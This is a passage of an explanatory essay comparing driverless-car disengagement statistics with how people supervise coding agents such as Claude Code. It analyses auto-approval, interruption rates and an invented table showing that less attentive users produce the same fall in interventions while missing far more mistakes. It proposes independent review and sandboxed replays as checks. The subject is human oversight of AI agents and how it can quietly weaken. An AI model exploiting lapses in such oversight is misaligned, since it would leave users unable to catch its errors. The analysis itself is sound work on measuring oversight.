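Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can be wrong in either direction. A real driver might have avoided a simulated collision by swerving, or been too distracted to brake where the model brakes. The models are Waymo's own and allow only one reaction to each situation. The 57% wouldn't apply to ordinary owners, because Waymo chose test drivers with good records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. Driverless crash rates don't need this correction because nobody is there to take over.

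### Why miles per disengagement could not rank companies

California's disengagement reports did not let readers distinguish necessary takeovers from cautious ones. In the earlier example, the imaginary car would go about 2,000 miles per disengagement with the careful driver and 10,000 with the relaxed one. A ranking by this measure would put the relaxed driver's company far ahead, even though both companies used the same car and the relaxed driver's had five crashes while the other had one.

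Companies also had to decide which takeovers fell under the state's definition. A company with 29,000 takeovers would report 290 more disengagements if it classified another 1% of them as relevant to safety. A small difference in how two companies read the rule could therefore change their reported counts more than a large difference between their cars.

Finally, each company chose where to test, and the reports lacked the mileage by road type needed to adjust for this. A company could still learn from its own figures over time if its routes, instructions to drivers and reporting rules stayed the same. But a company would move to harder streets as its cars improved, which could make its figures worse.

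### How people supervise a coding agent

Users of coding agents can also choose how closely to supervise them. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

The same shift helps explain why experienced users interrupt more often than newcomers. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to stop it after it has gone wrong. Newcomers' lower interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that they intervene less or that the agent makes fewer mistakes for them.

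The earlier figures for human involvement, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, are upper limits, because the language model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses take up the user's time but aren't counted as interruptions, so an agent that asked more questions could be interrupted less often without needing less human attention.

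Users interrupt for many reasons other than a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

Product changes can also alter the rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that, on several plans, an automated check will by default replace the user's approval of each action. Approvals will therefore fall sharply, even if the agent and its tasks stay the same.

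### What a fall in interventions can mean

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent may have improved, the tasks may have become easier, or the staff may have paid less attention. In the following invented example, each of these changes produces the same fall. At first, the agent makes 2 mistakes in an easy session and 10 in a hard one, half of the sessions are hard, and users catch 90% of the mistakes. Every intervention corrects one mistake.

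| | Mistakes, easy session | Mistakes, hard session | Hard sessions | Mistakes caught | Interventions per session | Mistakes missed per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Better agent | 1.2 | 6.1 | 50% | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Easier tasks | 2 | 10 | 21% | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Less attentive users | 2 | 10 | 50% | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Interventions fall by 39% in each case. But if users have become less attentive, the number of mistakes they miss more than quadruples.

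Anthropic also reports that the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. This is consistent with the agent having improved, since if users had only become less attentive, more mistakes should have got through and lowered the success rate. But Anthropic used Claude to judge the tasks' difficulty and whether they succeeded, and Claude may miss some of the same mistakes as an inattentive user. The average number of interventions also covers sessions of every difficulty, so a shift toward easier work could explain part of the fall in interventions.

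Tesla draws a similar conclusion from its own falling disengagement rate, and says that its system is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more. Its collision data are more objective evidence for this, because an airbag deploys whether or not the driver was paying attention. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions in supervised driving fell by 40% to 43% on every type of road except highways, where it rose by 17%. That rise could easily be due to chance.

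### Records that would separate the explanations

To tell whether the agent improved or the tasks got easier, a company needs to record each task's difficulty before the agent starts, for example by estimating how long the task would take a person. In the example, interventions would stay at 1.8 per easy session and 9 per hard session if the tasks had become easier, but would fall to 1.1 and 5.5 if the agent had improved.

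These rates would also fall to 1.1 and 5.5 if users had become less attentive, so adjusting for difficulty is not enough to show that the agent improved. The company also needs someone other than the user to check the finished work in a random sample of sessions. The sample should include sessions without interventions, because those are where an inattentive user is most likely to have missed mistakes. In 100 sessions from the example, reviewers would find about 60 missed mistakes at first. Later they would find about 37 if the agent had improved, or 270 if users had become less attentive.

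The company should also record who supervised each session, how experienced they were and whether they had turned on automatic approval. Suppose that newcomers interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%. If newcomers' share of turns grew from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would fall from 8.2% to 6.6%, even if neither group changed its habits. This could matter in practice, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Following the same users over time would remove the effect of newcomers joining.

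Users' attention is harder to record than their experience. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera and reports that the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before 2.5% of the system's lane changes. A coding agent's logs might show whether the user opened the changed files before accepting them, but not how carefully they read them.

A company could adapt Waymo's method to find out which interventions were necessary. It would save the project's files and the agent's conversation at each interruption, then let a copy of the agent continue from that point in an isolated environment. A reviewer could check whether the copy corrects the mistake without help. For most coding tasks this would be simpler than simulating traffic, because nobody would have to predict how other drivers would react.
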